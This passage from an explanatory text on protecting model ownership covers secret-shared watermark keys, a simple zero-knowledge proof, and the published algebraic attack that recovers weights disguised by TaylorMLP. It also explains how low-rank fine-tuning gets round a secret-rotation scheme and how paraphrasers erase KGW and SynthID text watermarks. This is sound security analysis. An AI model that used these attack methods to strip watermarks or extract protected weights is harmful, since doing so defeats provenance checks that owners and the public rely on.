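The owner can reduce this risk by dividing the key between two registrars. Take the four weights from the earlier example, multiplied by ten to give whole numbers, (2, −1, 4, 1), and the key column (1, −1, 1, 1). The projection is 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 8. The owner draws a random share, (5, 2, −3, 7), and subtracts it from the column to get the other share, (−4, −3, 4, −6). Each registrar projects the weights onto one share:

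- 10 − 2 − 12 + 7 = 3
- −8 + 3 + 16 − 6 = 5

The results add up to 8, and neither registrar has seen the column. (To hide it perfectly, the shares have to wrap around at some large number, like hours on a clock.)

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the registrars. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The same shares give a simple proof that comes close to this:

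1. The owner commits to both shares. With a suitable type of commitment, the judge can check that they add up to the registered column without seeing either.
2. The owner announces the two projections, 3 and 5.
3. The judge tosses a coin to choose a share, and the owner opens it.
4. The judge recomputes that share's projection.

An owner who lies about the total must lie about at least one of the projections, and the judge catches that lie at least half the time. If they repeat the check 40 times with fresh shares, a liar escapes about once in a trillion attempts. The judge sees only random-looking shares but learns the total, which gives one equation about the column. After 576 proofs on models that are different enough, someone could solve for a whole column of the 2017 key. More complex proofs avoid this by showing only whether the total is above or below zero.

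The work involved depends on what the owner has to prove. For the 2017 scheme's 147,456 key entries, 40 rounds of the simple proof would send about 5.9 million numbers, or 190 megabytes at 32 bytes each, which is practical for a lawsuit. Secret trigger images need much more computation, because the proof has to cover everything the network calculates. A standard 50-layer image classifier does about four billion multiplications per image, so 100 triggers would take nearly three million times as many multiplications as reading the projections.

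A zero-knowledge proof hides the key, including any signs that someone fitted it to the finished model, so a forger could use one to prove that his fitted key works. The judge therefore needs a commitment to the key dated before the model's release. If the scheme derives the message from a hash of the key, the proof has to cover the hash as well. The owner should also refuse to run the proof on models that strangers submit, because doing so would amount to offering a public detector.

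### Releasing weights in disguise

TaylorMLP, from 2024, was an attempt to let people run a language model on their own computers without learning all its weights. It disguises layers in which a signal z passes through a curved function, Act, before the model multiplies it by a weight W. Near a chosen point z₀, a polynomial called a Taylor series approximates the curve. The owner releases z₀ and the polynomial's coefficients

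Θₙ = W × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the function's nth derivative and b is a hidden constant. The disguised model is up to eight times slower, so the owner could give it away and sell the fast version.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, showed how an attacker can recover W and z₀ + b from the coefficients. Every coefficient contains the same W, so dividing one by another cancels it and leaves an equation whose only unknown is z₀ + b. Suppose the function is x³, with W = 0.5 and z₀ + b = 2. At x = 2, the first derivative, 3x², is 12, so Θ₁ = 0.5 × 12 = 6. The second, 6x, is also 12, so Θ₂ = 0.5 × 12/2 = 3. For this function, Θ₁/Θ₂ equals z₀ + b, so the attacker gets 6/3 = 2 and then finds W = 3/(3 × 2) = 0.5. The functions in real models are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equations numerically.

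The attack recovered 99.76% to 100% of the disguised weights in six models, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the original. Attacking the largest model, with 13 billion weights, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and would have cost about $0.22 in rented computing time. TaylorMLP has no key, so an attacker who knows how it works already has everything he needs. Yang and colleagues add that a developer who has released a model this way can't easily switch to another scheme.

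Adding a key would not be enough, because customers need to be able to run the model. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* therefore uses a key only to hinder certain easy edits, such as strengthening or weakening individual features. The owner secretly rotates the model's internal signals and adjusts the next layer to compensate, so the model works as before but those edits become hard to express without the key. In a two-layer linear model with d internal signals, someone who tries the same type of edit in the released coordinates captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of the intended edit, provided that the intended adjustments average to zero. For 4,096 signals, that is about 0.05%.

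A secret rotation doesn't change an edit's rank, which is the number of independent directions the edit involves. An attacker can therefore use a popular low-rank fine-tuning method, and needs no higher rank than the key-holder does. If a related public model exists, the attacker may also be able to recover the rotation by aligning the two models. The key makes some editing tools less useful but doesn't stop a determined attacker from changing the model.

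### Keeping the design private as well

Owners could also keep part of the design secret to delay attackers. An attacker who can't query the detector may not know whether the attack worked. Owners can use the delay to watch for suspicious activity or change the system.

For text watermarks, hiding the design does little to prevent erasure. In the tests on OPT-1.3B, a paraphrasing program trained to defeat only the fixed-list watermark also erased 93% of the signal from KGW-4 and 66% from SynthID, although their designs are quite different. Forgers gain more from knowing the design, because they need to know which words to group together when they count. But according to *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, attackers can identify an undisclosed scheme with a few queries, so hiding the design may not delay forgers for long.

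Outsiders can't test a secret design. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained how their text watermarks work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the exact versions they use. The researchers therefore tested the version of SynthID that Google released, and their results may not apply exactly to the other two watermarks. TaylorMLP's developers measured its accuracy and speed and argued informally that it was secure, but they did not try hard to break it. Outsiders found the flaw because they could read the method. If the method had been secret, anyone who worked out the file format could have exploited the flaw with the same algebra without telling the owner.

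A provider can reasonably hide settings it can change, if the watermark would still be secure after they leaked. Hiding them is more useful on a server than in a published file, because the provider can change the server's settings after a leak, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can wait years for the design to become known and then attack the same copy.
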